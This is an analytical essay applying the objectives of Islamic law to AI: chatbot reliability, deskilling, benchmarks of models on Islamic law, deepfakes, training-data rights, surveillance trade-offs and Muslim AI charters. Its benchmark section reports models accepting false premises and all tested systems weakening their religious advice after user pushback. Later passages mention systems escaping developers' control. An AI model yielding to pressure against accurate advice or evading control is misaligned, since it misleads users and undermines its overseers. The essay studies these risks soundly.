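A chatbot has no honesty to vouch for and often gives no chain of sources, but testers can check its reliability by asking it questions whose answers they know. They might find it reliable on drug interactions but unreliable on hadith, and they would have to repeat the tests whenever the developer changed the model. Hadith critics faced a similar problem with transmitters whose memory failed in old age, and they separated the reports each man gave before his decline from those he gave after it.

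The need for a record is more pressing now that models are often more accurate than the people using them. The appendix to AbuTaleb and colleagues' paper cites a study that described the diagnostic reasoning of OpenAI's o1-preview, a model from 2024, as superhuman. Suppose a model answers 95 out of 100 medical questions correctly and a patient would get 60 right by herself. If she overrules the model whenever they disagree, she will still get 60 right, so consulting it won't have improved her accuracy. Distrusting the model helps her only if she can check its answer against something better than her own opinion, such as a laboratory test or a doctor. Without such a check, ignoring the model is also a risk.

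AbuTaleb and colleagues defend their starting point by calling language models extraordinarily powerful next-word predictors, which aim at plausibility rather than truth. This describes much of how developers train the models, but it doesn't establish how often the models are right. A model can predict the next word in a medical textbook much better if it has learned some medicine. AbuTaleb and colleagues concede this in their appendix, where they explain that a model learns the patterns and meanings in language and far more than the next word. Plausibility is also no longer the only aim, because developers train newer models by rewarding correct answers to problems in mathematics and programming.

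The better reason for suspicion is that a confident tone in a model's sentence is poor evidence that the sentence is true. This holds however the model works inside. In one respect the problem grows as models improve, because users who find an error in only one of every hundred answers will stop looking for errors.

Suspicion is least effective against the loss of skill, and it depends on skill itself. As PsyPost notes, people must keep enough expertise to evaluate AI output. A student who never learned to set up an equation can't check one, however suspicious she is. Among the early Muslims, a small class of trained critics investigated transmitters for everyone, so not every believer was expected to do it. A community could likewise treat checking AI as a communal duty, but it would have to make sure that enough people kept acquiring the expertise.

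### Whether epistemic harm can threaten a necessity

Ibn Ashur writes that a defect in one person's mind leads to partial corruption, while a defect in the minds of a whole community leads to evil that is "total and devastating". He was thinking of alcohol and drugs, but his reason, that disordered minds lead to disordered conduct, would apply whatever caused the disorder.

The evidence so far shows nothing like the disorder and loss of life that al-Shatibi thought would follow the loss of a necessity. A country can still run its hospitals if its students get worse at word problems. The harms researchers have measured affect needs rather than necessities, but they are serious enough to justify rules for schools and companies that sell tutoring software.

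The harm could reach the higher rank. Suppose that during an epidemic most people could not tell real health advice from forgeries and ignored both, or that hospitals and courts ran on AI systems and nobody had kept the knowledge needed to notice when the systems were wrong. In either case, affairs would fall into disorder in al-Shatibi's sense, and people would die. A jurist could then act on the preservation of life alone, without relying on the broad reading.

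It is harder to say whether such a harm could be worse than a physical one. The usual order of the objectives puts life before intellect, and jurists let a choking man wash down his food with wine if he has nothing else to drink, even though wine clouds the mind. But Al-Ghazali compares the soul to a rider and the body to a horse, and says that the rider's blindness is a greater disaster than the horse's. He means blindness to religious truth, but the comparison suits a society too. If its members can no longer judge well, they will also be less able to notice physical dangers, including those from AI.

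How the loss of judgement compares with the loss of life depends largely on whether people can recover. Students who forget algebra can relearn it the next year, but death is permanent. Lost judgement would be as final as death only if a community lost the people able to teach it to the next generation, much as Umar feared that parts of the Quran would be lost when so many of its reciters were killed in battle. A community that had lost those teachers might be worse off than one that had lost many lives in a flood but kept its teachers. Human extinction would still be worse than either, since it would end every intellect along with every life.

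## Religion, lineage and property, and conflicts between objectives

Islamic law also aims to preserve religion, lineage and property, and an AI system can harm these without harming anyone's life or mind. It can teach someone to pray wrongly, put a woman's face on a pornographic video, or replace an illustrator after training on her drawings.

### What models know about Islam

In mid-2025 ChatGPT was telling users that washing the knees was a preferred step in ablution, the washing before prayer. Kadous, Elsayed and colleagues (2026) point out in *Ansari* that no verse, hadith or school of law mentions it. One extra step hardly threatens anyone's religion, but al-Shatibi counted prayer among the things that secure the existence of religion. A system that misinformed millions of people about worship could therefore affect a necessity. How often models get Islam wrong matters for this reason,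 and two tests from early 2026 seem to show very different error rates.

*IslamicLegalBench* (Elmahjub, Qadir and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models on 718 questions that required written answers. An expert in Islamic law drew the questions from 38 Sunni and Shia legal texts spanning some 1,200 years. The best model, GPT-5, got 67.7 per cent fully right, and the worst got 31 per cent. *IslamicMMLU* (Abdelaal, Al Haffar and colleagues, 2026) tested 26 models on 10,013 multiple-choice questions in Arabic about the Quran, hadith and Sunni law. Average accuracy ranged from 39.8 per cent for GPT-3.5-turbo, an older model, to 93.8 per cent for Gemini 3 Flash.

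The choice of models does not explain the difference, because four models took both tests and each scored roughly 20 to 28 points lower on the first. The last row of the table shows Ansari, the Islamic assistant that Kadous and his co-authors built.

| Model | IslamicMMLU (%) | IslamicLegalBench (%) | False premises accepted (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 89.9 | 67.7 | 18 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 86.2 | 65.6 | 8 |
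| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 90.3 | 62.8 | 8 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 66.7 | 46.8 | 41 |
| Ansari | 94.2 | 64.5 | 4 |

Much of the gap probably comes from the format. A model that sees four options only has to recognise the right one, and it can rule out wrong answers to reach one it could not have produced unaided. Blind guessing adds little to a strong model's score. GPT-5, for example, would score 89.9 per cent if it knew 86.5 per cent of the answers and guessed the rest. *IslamicTurathBench* (Gaben, Sbahi and colleagues, 2026) tested ten systems on both kinds of question, drawn from the same 35 works. The systems averaged 81 per cent on multiple choice and 57 per cent when they had to write an answer from memory. Scholars of Islamic studies who answered a sample of the questions also did worse from memory, scoring 75 per cent compared with 88 per cent on multiple choice.

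The two tests also cover different material. A third of a model's IslamicMMLU score comes from the Quran, which is widely available online, while Elmahjub and colleagues favoured legal works that are uncommon online. They also gave full marks only to answers that contained every essential element. GPT-5 could explain the reason for a ruling 78 per cent of the time but list the conditions of a ruling correctly only 47 per cent of the time. A human student would probably find the list easier. This pattern is risky because a good explanation may lead users to trust an incorrect list.

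Elmahjub and colleagues also put false premises in 51 questions. They report in their abstract that six of the nine models accepted more than 40 per cent of them, but their detailed results show that five did, or four when the prompts included no worked examples. These were all open models, and the four closed models accepted between 6 and 25 per cent. Forty-five of the premises concerned a book's author, period or school, and only six concerned the law itself, such as the assumption that a marriage needs four witnesses. Six questions are too few to show how models respond to a believer who has misunderstood a rule.

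Newer systems have improved more on one test than on the other. Ansari searches the Quran, hadith collections and a large legal encyclopaedia before it answers, and in May 2026 it led the IslamicMMLU rankings. A version built on Gemini 3.1 Pro, which is newer than any model in the original IslamicLegalBench test, challenged 96 per cent of the false premises but answered only 64.5 per cent of the questions correctly. Searching a collection evidently doesn't help much with questions about books that aren't in it.

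Knowing the law also doesn't guarantee good advice. *JaleesBench* (Kadous and Olsen, 2026) poses 140 dilemmas in the words of ordinary users. In one, a woman wants to tell her team what a credit-stealing colleague is really like. Two AI judges scored the advice from −1 to +1 against the relevant verses and hadiths, which in this case concern backbiting. After one round of pushback, GPT-5.5 averaged +0.28 if the user had not mentioned being Muslim, +0.73 if one line said so, and +0.87 if it also had a one-page guide. All eight systems weakened their advice when users pushed back. *FaithfulBench* (Kadous, Olsen and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models, including Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Terra. Their advice to Sunni Muslims who did not mention their faith still averaged below zero, and one line mentioning it raised the score by about half a point.

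Secular advice to someone who has said nothing about religion probably does not damage her religion, since a model that guessed people's faith would often guess wrong. A model's giving way under pressure is more worrying when the user has asked for advice within her faith. The scores also depend on contested rulings. Ansari got the lowest mark for telling one user that he could reconcile two brothers by inventing kind words that neither had said, citing a hadith that permits untruths to make peace. But some classical jurists took that hadith literally, while others allowed only ambiguous wording.

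Some of these errors have a technical remedy. In *Fanar-Sadiq*, Abbas, Ouzzani and colleagues (2026) describe a system from Qatar that retrieves the exact text of verses instead of generating it, cites sources for its rulings, and uses an ordinary calculator for alms and inheritance. Where the schools divide an estate differently, it shows both results. Its weak point is choosing the right tool for each question, which it did for 90 per cent of 700 test questions. General chatbots are harder to check. *AI and Authenticity in Islamic Research* (2026), which compares six of them, reports that their answers often omit hadith numbers, scholars' names and full references.

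### Deepfakes, honour and lineage

AI usually affects lineage through honour, which Ibn al-Subki added as a sixth objective. The standard example is the deepfake, a realistic fake image, recording or video of a real person. *Preventing AI Deepfake Abuse* (Uriawan, Rahman and colleagues, 2025) reviews ten studies and builds a framework around honour. It describes victims of fake pornography who suffer trauma, stigma and exclusion, with women often the worst affected, but does not estimate their number.

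Uriawan and colleagues start with values that protect honour: trustworthiness, justice, and the verification of news that Quran 49:6 commands. They then derive a safeguard from each value. In their view, trustworthiness requires developers to put a permanent watermark on AI-generated content, justice requires ethical audits of models, and verification requires schools to teach digital literacy. They also want Indonesian law to recognise damage to reputation as a harm in itself and to let victims have material about them erased.

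The second step is weaker. A bias audit would not stop a model that humiliates everyone equally. Watermarks and careful viewing keep people from believing a fake, but a woman whose face appears in a pornographic video suffers even if every viewer knows it is fake. A right to have the video erased would help her more, as would a model that refused to make it.

Uriawan and colleagues admit that nobody has tested the framework, that forgers will learn to evade watermarks, and that protecting honour could turn into censorship. For example, a minister filmed taking a bribe could try to suppress the video by saying it damages his honour. Limiting the rules to fabricated material would remove much of that danger, provided someone other than the minister decides what is fabricated.

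They say little about lineage itself, but the classical law of slander could connect it to fake videos. Jurists apply the penalty for slander to anyone who falsely accuses a chaste person of unlawful sex or denies that someone is his father's child. A fake video of a married woman with another man amounts to the first accusation and could lead to the second, because relatives could use it to dispute her child's paternity and inheritance. The Quran requires four witnesses for an accusation of unlawful sex (24:4), so the video alone would not prove it in a classical court. A modern court that accepts recordings as evidence is more vulnerable to such a fake.

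### Training data and lost work

The Quran forbids people to consume one another's property wrongfully and permits trade by mutual consent (4:29). AI companies have trained models on vast numbers of books and pictures without asking the people who made them. In 2025 Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle a lawsuit by authors whose books it had downloaded from pirate libraries.

A jurist would first have to decide whether a text is property. Classical Hanafi jurists mostly confined property to physical things, but in 1988 the International Islamic Fiqh Academy held that authors' rights have financial value and that the sharia protects them. On that view, downloading pirated books is clearly wrong.

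A company that buys a copy of each book and trains on it is harder to judge. A student who buys a book and learns from it owes the author nothing more, and Muslim scholars have long regarded spreading knowledge as a merit. The company could say that its model does the same. An author could answer that no student ever learned from every book at once and then sold the results to millions of people. That difference is real, but it has more to do with competition than with taking the author's property.

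An illustrator who loses her customers to an image generator never owned their future orders, so she has not been robbed. Classical law does not generally compensate a trader whose rival sells more cheaply. Her loss fits better under securing property, where jurists place work and trade. This gives her a claim to support from the community, such as the temporary income and chance of meaningful work that Ghaly thinks displaced workers deserve, but not a right to have the generator switched off. Her case is much stronger if the company trained the generator on her drawings without permission.

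Religion and property can also conflict. Elmahjub and colleagues want developers to train models on far larger collections of Islamic law. The classical authors died centuries ago, but modern editors and translators may have rights in their editions. A developer can usually serve both objectives by paying them.

### Which objective comes first

When one objective must be sacrificed for another, most jurists follow al-Ghazali's order: religion, life, intellect, lineage, property. They disagree about parts of it, and al-Amidi put lineage before intellect. The order applies only between interests of the same rank. A necessity outweighs a need or a refinement, whichever objectives they serve. For instance, a patient may undress for a surgeon, because the operation is necessary to protect life and covering the body is usually classed as a refinement.

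Jurists who put religion first argue that God created people to worship Him (51:56) and that the next life matters more than this one. The argument for putting life first starts from cases where the law does so. A sick person may break the fast, and someone at prayer must stop to save a drowning man. The most famous case is that of Ammar ibn Yasir, an early Muslim whom the Meccans tortured until he spoke against the Prophet. When the Prophet asked about the state of his heart, Ammar said it was at rest in faith. The Prophet told him to do the same if they tortured him again. Quran 16:106 exempts from blame anyone who denies the faith under compulsion while his heart remains firm.

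Al-Amidi knew of such arguments and replied that these concessions affect the branches of religion, not its root. Ammar's case supports him, since Ammar gave up only words. Many jurists also thought it better to refuse to say such words and die, although a starving person must eat carrion to live. So life can come before the outward profession of faith, at least if the believer chooses, but the case does not show that life comes before faith itself.

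### A surveillance system that saves lives

Suppose a city uses a network of AI cameras to find missing children and stop attacks, which saves forty lives a year. The police also use the network to record who attends a religious minority's places of worship, and they detain people for praying.

If the cameras only made policing cheaper or reduced shoplifting, that benefit would rank too low to justify locking people up for their worship. But saving lives and being able to practise one's religion are both necessities, so the jurist has to consult the order of the objectives.

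If religion ranks first, the system must be removed, even if it would save forty thousand lives. But this assumes that preserving religion means protecting the minority's religion. Al-Ghazali's evidence for the objective included the punishment of people who spread heretical innovations, so an official who regarded the minority as heretics could cite the same objective in favour of the cameras. Ibn Ashur's freedom of belief rules out that argument. Quran 22:40 also counts against it, because the verse describes God's protection of monasteries, churches and synagogues as well as mosques. The jurist therefore has to decide whose religion the objective protects before using the ranking to settle the case.

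Putting life first seems to favour the cameras. The official could argue that the minority can hide their faith, as Ammar did, while the dead cannot come back. But Ammar's permission to hide his faith did not make it lawful to torture him. The official would also have to count any deaths in custody as losses of life.

A better approach is to ask whether the benefit is possible without the harm. Finding a lost child does not require a list of worshippers. A jurist could allow searches for a named person with a judge's approval and forbid the police to keep any other records. If an independent court can enforce those limits, most of the forty lives might still be saved without the persecution. If the persecutors control the court, the limits would do little, and a company that sells the persecutors the system is much like someone who sells weapons in wartime. The principle of blocking the means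 would then forbid the sale, whichever objective ranks higher.

### A medical AI and doctors who lose their skill

Suppose 40 of every 1,000 patients with a dangerous infection die when doctors diagnose them unaided, and an AI system reduces this to 30. After relying on it for some years, the doctors lose much of their diagnostic skill, and 50 of every 1,000 patients die when the system is unavailable.

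The rules agree here because life ranks above intellect, and diagnostic skill, as an acquired ability, is ordinarily a need rather than a necessity. A hospital therefore should not withhold the system from patients merely to preserve its doctors' skills. The answer was much less clear for students' essays, where no life depended on the tool.

But doctors' skill matters mainly because it saves lives, so the comparison is between patients now and patients later. The order of the objectives can't settle that, so the jurist needs numbers. On these figures, the hospital saves lives overall as long as the system works more than half the time. If it failed on one day in a hundred, about 30.2 patients per 1,000 would die, still far fewer than 40.

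But the average doesn't show the worst case. If every hospital in the country used the same system and a new disease appeared that it could not recognise, it would fail everywhere at once, and perhaps nobody would notice for weeks. The ranking provides no way to weigh the uncertain prospect of such a failure against the ten lives per thousand, which are nearly certain.

Al-Ghazali counted medicine among the communal duties, so it is enough for some doctors to keep the skill of diagnosis. A health service could meet this duty by requiring some doctors to record their own diagnosis before they see the machine's. If that took a minute, the delay would harm few patients. If an infection moved so fast that a minute mattered, the doctors could practise on old cases instead.

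## Whether sorting harms under five headings decides anything

In the hospital case, ranking life above intellect settled little until somebody supplied death rates. Many published papers on AI and the objectives stop before that stage. They list the harms of AI, classify each one under religion, life, intellect, lineage or property, and recommend caution. If they would have recommended the same caution without classifying the harms, a jurist could skip the classification.

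### Five assessments compared

*Exploring Opportunities and Risks of Artificial Intelligence Research for Islamic Ethical Guidelines* (Nawi, Khamis and colleagues, 2023), the earliest of five assessments from Malaysia, Indonesia, Nigeria and Pakistan, hardly uses the objectives. It sorts the risks under four headings taken from the philosopher Luciano Floridi and his co-authors: lost skills, lost responsibility, lost control and lost self-determination. A fatal crash in a self-driving Tesla therefore appears under lost self-determination, though a death would seem to belong under the objective of preserving life. The objectives come in mainly at the end, as the recommended basis for a future guideline.

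The Indonesian paper, *Challenges and Threats of Artificial Intelligence in Maqasid Sharia Perspective* (Lusiana, Harun and colleagues, 2024), goes sector by sector, from the economy to the courts, and takes many of its facts from news sites and blogs. *Exploring the Ethical Governance of Artificial Intelligence from an Islamic Ethical Perspective*, by two Nigerian lecturers, Kannike and Fahm (2025), combines the objectives with justice, excellence and the oneness of God, and applies them to medical diagnosis, Islamic finance and self-driving cars. *Artificial Intelligence Ethics in the Light of Islamic Jurisprudence*, by Din and Aslam (2025) in Pakistan, takes the objectives one at a time. It supports each with a verse or a hadith, and all but lineage with a sentence from a classical scholar.

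The fifth is the Maqasid-Driven Ethical AI Framework, which Masnih Mustapa presented at a conference in 2025. *Integration of AI (Artificial Intelligence) Tecnology in Islamc-Based Counseling*, by As Salamah, describes the framework and adopts its approach.

| Assessment | Harm to life | Harm to intellect | Evidence | Verdict | Catastrophic risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nawi and colleagues | None filed here | None filed here | Earlier studies and news reports | Build a guideline on the objectives | Stephen Hawking's warning, not linked to life |
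| Lusiana and colleagues | Leaks of personal data | Dependence on AI's answers | Largely news sites and blogs | Use AI under supervision and regulation | Elon Musk's warning, in passing |
| Kannike and Fahm | Misdiagnosis, road crashes | Listed but not developed | Case studies without figures | Use AI with oversight, transparency and fair access | None in the case studies |
| Din and Aslam | Autonomous weapons | Deepfakes, misinformation, addictive content | Scripture, classical scholars, AI ethics literature | Prohibit the weapons, add safeguards against the rest | A book on superintelligence, cited on inequality |
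| Mustapa's framework | Medical AI that replaces people, loss of privacy | Passivity, dependence, loss of privacy | Conceptual argument | Use AI to support people | None in As Salamah's account |

None of the five papers connects the preservation of life with human extinction. Nawi and colleagues come closest, reporting that leading technologists worry about systems that write their own algorithms and surpass human intelligence, but they respond only that AI should serve human self-determination. They also saw no evidence in 2023 that such AI could exist before 2050, which few forecasters would say now. Din and Aslam cite Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, which is mostly about machines that escape human control, but they use it to warn that badly aligned machines could deepen inequality.

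The oddest case is in the Indonesian paper, where Lusiana and colleagues list danger to the further development of human civilisation among the social threats of AI. They explain this threat in terms of people becoming unsociable and intolerant, and they assign it to the objective of lineage.

The omission of extinction probably has little to do with the objectives. Sorting covers only the harms someone has already listed, and the harms here came from the press and from general work on AI ethics, where bias, privacy and jobs dominate. An author who began by asking what could destroy each objective altogether would have quickly reached extinction under the heading of life.

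### Which verdicts need the objectives

One way to test the five headings is to compare the judgments they lead to with a list of principles not based on Islam. Nawi and colleagues summarise one from a British House of Lords committee in 2018. In their summary, AI should serve the common good, be intelligible and fair, and respect people's data and privacy. Everyone should have the chance to learn alongside it, and nobody should give it autonomous power to hurt, destroy or deceive human beings.

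One can reach every verdict on life or intellect in these papers without the objectives. The last principle on the House of Lords list already covers Din and Aslam's ban on autonomous weapons and most of their case against deepfakes. The privacy principle covers the data leaks that worry Lusiana and colleagues. Oversight and transparency in medical AI, which Kannike and Fahm want, follow from intelligibility and fairness. The list does not directly cover dependence on AI, but Floridi's scheme does, under lost skills and lost self-determination. Another Indonesian framework, *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence in Maqāṣid Al-Sharīa's Perspective*, bases the fight against misinformation on the preservation of intellect, but many secular codes also recommend fighting misinformation.

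Agreement with a secular list need not trouble a proponent. Al-Ghazali claimed that no law aiming at human welfare could fail to protect the five interests, so he would have expected a sensible secular list to match his. The objectives are also useful because they give a believer a religious reason to follow rules she might otherwise regard as foreign. But a ministry that already has the secular list would learn nothing new from them about which systems to restrict.

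The other objectives make more difference. Under lineage, Din and Aslam accept AI that helps treat infertility within a lawful marriage, and reject any application that could obscure who a child's biological parents are. They would not let a clinic use AI to match patients with sperm donors, which a secular regulator would usually allow if everybody consented. Under religion, they want qualified scholars to check AI-generated religious content, which no secular code requires.

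In both cases a specific text supports the objective. Din and Aslam cite a hadith that bars from Paradise anyone who knowingly claims a false father, and a verse against speaking about God without knowledge (7:33). The objective lets them extend these texts to technologies the texts do not mention.

The choice of heading could also change verdicts about life and intellect, if an author used it to settle a conflict. Suppose that during an epidemic a government wants an AI system to read the location of every phone and find people who were near a patient. Lusiana and colleagues file privacy under life, so life would be at stake on both sides and ranking the objectives could not settle the conflict. Mustapa files privacy under both life and intellect. Someone who filed it under honour, as a lesser interest, would let the government go ahead. None of these authors defends their choice of heading.

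The order of the five headings is not fixed either. Nawi and colleagues put property ahead of intellect, whereas al-Ghazali put property last, and they add that the order may change with needs and circumstances. The ranking therefore cannot settle a hard case, because anyone may rearrange it when one arises.

### The charge of elasticity

Critics complain that the objectives are broad enough to fit anything. Nearly every interest helps somebody to worship, live, think, raise a family or earn money, so a determined writer can place it under one of the five headings. After listing the five, Kannike and Fahm write that privacy breaches contravene the "preservation of individual dignity and personal autonomy", which is not one of them. They also warn that electric cars, combined with self-driving technology, could put drivers and car workers out of work. They count this as a harm to the preservation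 of wealth, but the same argument would have favoured protecting carriage makers when cars replaced horse carriages.

Longer lists make the problem worse. Al-Ghazali used the five objectives to filter out false benefits, and each objective that modern scholars add makes the filter exclude less. Each addition also gives opponents another harm to cite, so a longer list supports more objections as well as more permissions. The number of possible conflicts also grows, from 10 pairs among five objectives to 276 among the 24 on Attia's list, and jurists have hardly discussed which objective should prevail in most of those pairs.

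Jurists who accept arguments from benefit reply that fitting under a heading was never enough. Al-Buti, who feared that such arguments would become an excuse for following desire, set out five conditions in a study that began as a doctoral thesis at al-Azhar in the 1960s. On his account, a jurist may rely on a benefit only if it:

1. falls within the objectives of the Lawgiver;
2. does not conflict with the Quran;
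3. does not conflict with the Sunna;
4. does not conflict with a sound analogy;
5. does not sacrifice an equal or greater benefit.

The AI papers meet al-Buti's first condition almost automatically, which was the critics' complaint. His second and third conditions call for a search for texts that might contradict the argument, but most of the authors quote texts that agree with them. Some of the quotations also fit badly. Din and Aslam object to opaque AI systems by citing Quran 2:283, which forbids witnesses to conceal testimony. But a witness who conceals testimony knows what they are hiding, whereas even the developers of an opaque model do not know how it reached its answer.

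Kannike and Fahm come closest to satisfying al-Buti when they turn to finance, because there they test a profitable practice against an existing prohibition. Islamic law forbids contracts that involve excessive uncertainty (*gharar*), and they ask whether an investment firm breaks this rule if its clients cannot follow how a model chooses their investments. They conclude that such firms need transparency and supervision by religious scholars. A jurist might first distinguish a client's uncertainty about what she is buying, which the classical rule addresses, from uncertainty about why it was recommended, which clients of human advisers have always faced in much the same way.

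None of the five papers works through an analogy with a settled case, so a jurist has little with which to check the fourth condition. Din and Aslam, for example, could have compared autonomous weapons with the catapult. Many classical jurists allowed an army to use catapults against a besieged town even though the stones might hit women and children, so the fact that a weapon might kill indiscriminately was not always enough to forbid it. Din and Aslam could answer that human beings aim a catapult and decide when to release it, and that they object to removing human moral judgement from the decision to kill. This would have been a better argument than the one they give, a sentence from the jurist Ibn Abidin against unjust killing, because it identifies what makes the new weapon different.

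Al-Buti's fifth condition is the hardest to meet. According to As Salamah, medical AI under Mustapa's framework should help save lives but should not completely replace people. If a system working alone saved more patients than one with a doctor in charge, keeping the doctor there would cost lives, and the condition would require a greater benefit to justify that. Reducing the risk of a failure that no one notices might be such a benefit, but someone has to make that case. Similarly, Lusiana and colleagues say that the loss of jobs to AI calls for justice in its use, but they do not compare the workers' losses with everyone else's gains.

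Calling the papers failures on this account would be harsh. Al-Buti was writing about rulings that rest on benefit, while many of the papers' recommendations are for audits, training and joint councils of scholars and engineers. No text forbids these, and a government can set them up without a fatwa.

His conditions also limit elasticity less than his defenders might hope. The second, third and fourth restrain a reformer who wants to set aside a text or an established ruling. Most questions about AI have no text to set aside, so those three exclude very little, and nearly everything depends on the fifth. Applying it means comparing numbers, likelihoods and alternatives. AbuTaleb and colleagues at the Yaqeen Institute at least try to make that comparison, but the five papers mostly leave it out.

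### A right to refuse AI

Some Muslim critics would not begin with a list of harms. Yaqub Chaudhary, a visiting scholar at Cambridge, objects to the question of what a good future with AI would look like, because anyone who answers it has already accepted that AI is coming. In an essay the Future of Life Institute published in 2024, he writes that talk of inevitable acceleration leaves people negotiating the terms of their surrender.

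Chaudhary draws on two stories about Moses in the Quran. In the first, Pharaoh's sorcerers make their ropes and staffs look like living snakes, and the trick keeps people in awe of Pharaoh. In Chaudhary's view, AI companies likewise present a machine that seems alive and hide the computing infrastructure and human labour that make it work. In the second, a man called al-Samiri persuades the Israelites to melt down their gold into a calf, which they worship because it seems to low. Chaudhary compares this to companies that melt humanity's books and pictures down into models, whose speech some people then treat with reverence.

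The first comparison is only partly fair, because the sorcerers' ropes never moved, while an AI system that finds a tumour on a scan has really found it. But his conclusion does not depend on AI being a trick. He thinks that in a good future, individuals and communities could refuse AI in their devices, services and institutions without suffering any disadvantage.

Islamic law already gives individuals some of this. If AI is merely permissible, as the International Islamic Fiqh Academy holds, a Muslim who leaves it alone does nothing wrong. But Nawi and colleagues regard improving human life as a communal duty, and they include AI research in it. On their view, individuals could still decline as long as enough others did the work, but a Muslim country that rejected AI altogether would be neglecting an obligation. Chaudhary could reply that the duty is to improve life and that AI is only one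 possible means.

The demand that people who refuse AI suffer no disadvantage goes too far in some cases. A translator who works without AI may finish half as many pages as her colleagues, and somebody would have to pay for the difference. The demand is much more reasonable when a bank closes its counters and leaves customers with only a chatbot, since people can hardly manage without a bank. A jurist could use the three ranks of interest to separate such cases, requiring a human alternative wherever a service meets a necessity or a need and leaving refinements to the market. Chaudhary's essay criticizes the older theory but offers no such criterion, so the theory is better on this point.

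A right to refuse would protect people from dependence much better than from catastrophe. A village that rejected every AI product would still die if a laboratory on another continent lost control of a system and it killed everyone. Only a refusal that bound every capable laboratory would prevent that. But Chaudhary's attack on inevitability matters for catastrophe too. A laboratory that defends a dangerous project by saying a rival would build the system anyway assumes that nobody can refuse, and Chaudhary gives Muslims a reason to demand proof of that assumption.

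### The heart as the seat of judgement

Another criticism is that the objectives protect the wrong faculty. Abdelnour (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Islamic Theology of Technology*, thinks Muslim writers have concentrated on how AI challenges the mind and neglected the heart (*qalb*). In the Quran, the heart understands as well as feels. One verse describes people who have hearts with which they do not understand (7:179), and another describes the revelation coming down upon the Prophet's heart (26:194). Abdelnour argues that Islamic theology has its own objectives, alongside those of the law, and that preserving the heart is central to them.

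The change of focus reveals some neglected harms. A lonely widower who talks to a chatbot every evening may reason as well as ever. He has lost no skill, and nobody has deceived him. A jurist who looked only for damage to the intellect would find little to object to. Abdelnour would ask what the habit is doing to the widower, and warns that if AI replaces human presence, it may eventually displace human love.

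His best evidence comes from al-Shatibi, who held that the purpose of the law is to free people from the rule of their own desires. An AI system that learns what its users like and supplies more of it works against that purpose, even if every item it supplies is harmless.

Abdelnour's remedy starts with the individual. He accepts that governments must regulate AI, but thinks regulation will remain hollow unless users examine their own intentions. He cites Quran 13:11, according to which God does not change a people's condition until they change what is in themselves. He leaves the question of how to reform the heart to further research.

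Abdelnour's reliance on intention has limits, as one of his own examples shows. He contrasts al-Khwarizmi, the ninth-century mathematician who developed algebra partly to divide inheritances as the Quran requires, with J. Robert Oppenheimer, who led the making of the atomic bomb. But the physicists who built the bomb also used algebra. An inventor's pious purpose does not determine how others later use the invention. Abdelnour also wavers on whether technology is neutral. He says that tools have no moral value in themselves, and soon afterwards that nobody can still believe technology to be neutral.

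A proponent of the objectives could answer in several ways. The quickest is to place the heart under religion, as Raquib and her co-authors did with the virtues. But that would confirm the charge that the headings are elastic, because a heading stretched to cover every objection explains very little.

A better question is how far heart and intellect differ. Al-Ghazali, on whom Abdelnour relies, wrote that both words can refer to the same inner faculty by which a person knows. His fourth sense of intellect, the power to foresee consequences and resist immediate pleasure, is close to what Abdelnour wants to protect. If intellect is read this broadly, preserving it would already cover much of the widower's case.

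The two approaches seem to suit different decisions. A regulator cannot check whether a programmer is sincere, and officials could use a law requiring sincerity to accuse their enemies of lacking it. Regulators therefore need rules about outward conduct, and Abdelnour himself relies on public benefit and blocking the means for these. Learning that his chatbot is lawful would not help the widower much, because he needs advice about how to live.

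### What official bodies have said

States and scholarly councils have more power than any of these writers to turn the objectives into rules, but their texts make little visible use of the objectives. The most widely adopted of these texts is the *Islamic World Artificial Intelligence Charter* (2024) of the Islamic World Educational, Scientific and Cultural Organization (ICESCO). According to the charter, ICESCO's executive council considered an outline in Rabat in December 2022, at first for a charter on both AI and the metaverse. The charter was meant to guide the use of AI in education, science and culture in line with the values of the Islamic world.

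ICESCO and SDAIA, the Saudi government's data and AI authority, launched the *Riyadh Charter on Artificial Intelligence for the Islamic World* in September 2024, and 53 member countries approved it in March 2025, according to its abstract (ICESCO and SDAIA, 2026). In December 2025, ICESCO announced an agreement with SDAIA to put the charter into effect (ICESCO, 2025).

Supporters of the Riyadh Charter on AI say it makes up for international charters that do not fully reflect Islamic values. MEA Tech Watch's *SDAIA and ICESCO Move to Activate Riyadh Charter on AI* lists among the charter's principles integrity and fairness, privacy and security, reliability and safety, transparency and accountability, and humanitarian values. None of these is named after an objective of Islamic law, and a reader could not tell from the list alone that it came from the Islamic world. Loss of control would fit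 most naturally under reliability and safety, a heading broad enough to cover both a faulty sensor and a system that nobody can switch off.

The International Islamic Fiqh Academy reviewed the charter before adopting its own resolution on AI in May 2025. ICESCO's director-general, Salim AlMalik, was also rapporteur of the academy's session on AI and chaired the committee that drafted its decisions (ICESCO, 2025). A jurist should therefore hesitate to count any agreement between the two texts as two separate opinions.

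Din and Aslam quote what they describe as a 2023 academy resolution on AI ethics, which urges Muslim states to cooperate. The 2025 resolution does not mention it and lists only earlier resolutions on moral rights, smart contracts and praying behind a telephone, radio or television, so the quotation needs checking before anyone relies on it.

The English version of the academy's resolution does not mention the five objectives, although its demand that AI bring benefit and prevent harm comes from the same theory. The resolution also forbids AI to insult beliefs, religions or religious symbols. Because the nouns are plural, the ban protects other faiths as well as Islam, which is closer to Ibn Ashur's freedom of belief than to al-Ghazali's penalties for heresy.

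Prominent official statements in Egypt and Indonesia deal with narrower matters and are unlikely to include a ruling on superintelligence. Egypt's fatwa authority, Dar al-Ifta, held an international conference in Cairo in August 2025 on training muftis for the age of AI. The Indonesian Council of Ulama's 2017 fatwa about social media forbids spreading slander, hoaxes and pornography, so it would also forbid posting a pornographic deepfake.

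The academy's resolution does not mention superintelligence or loss of control either, but one of its six conditions could apply to both. Under that condition, AI must not involve threats to individual, societal or national security. A system that might escape its developers' control and kill people would surely endanger all three. An official could apply the condition without knowing the theory of the objectives or settling whether preserving life includes the survival of humanity.

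How much the condition forbids depends on what "threats" means. If it means only attacks or plans for attacks, a developer with peaceful intentions would meet the condition, however poorly they understood their system. If it also includes well-founded dangers that nobody intends, a company that could not show how it would shut down its model would fail the condition, and the general permission to develop AI would not cover that model. The academy did not say which meaning it intended, or how likely a danger must be to count. It recommended further specialised symposiums on AI and its ethical implications, where its members could decide these questions.
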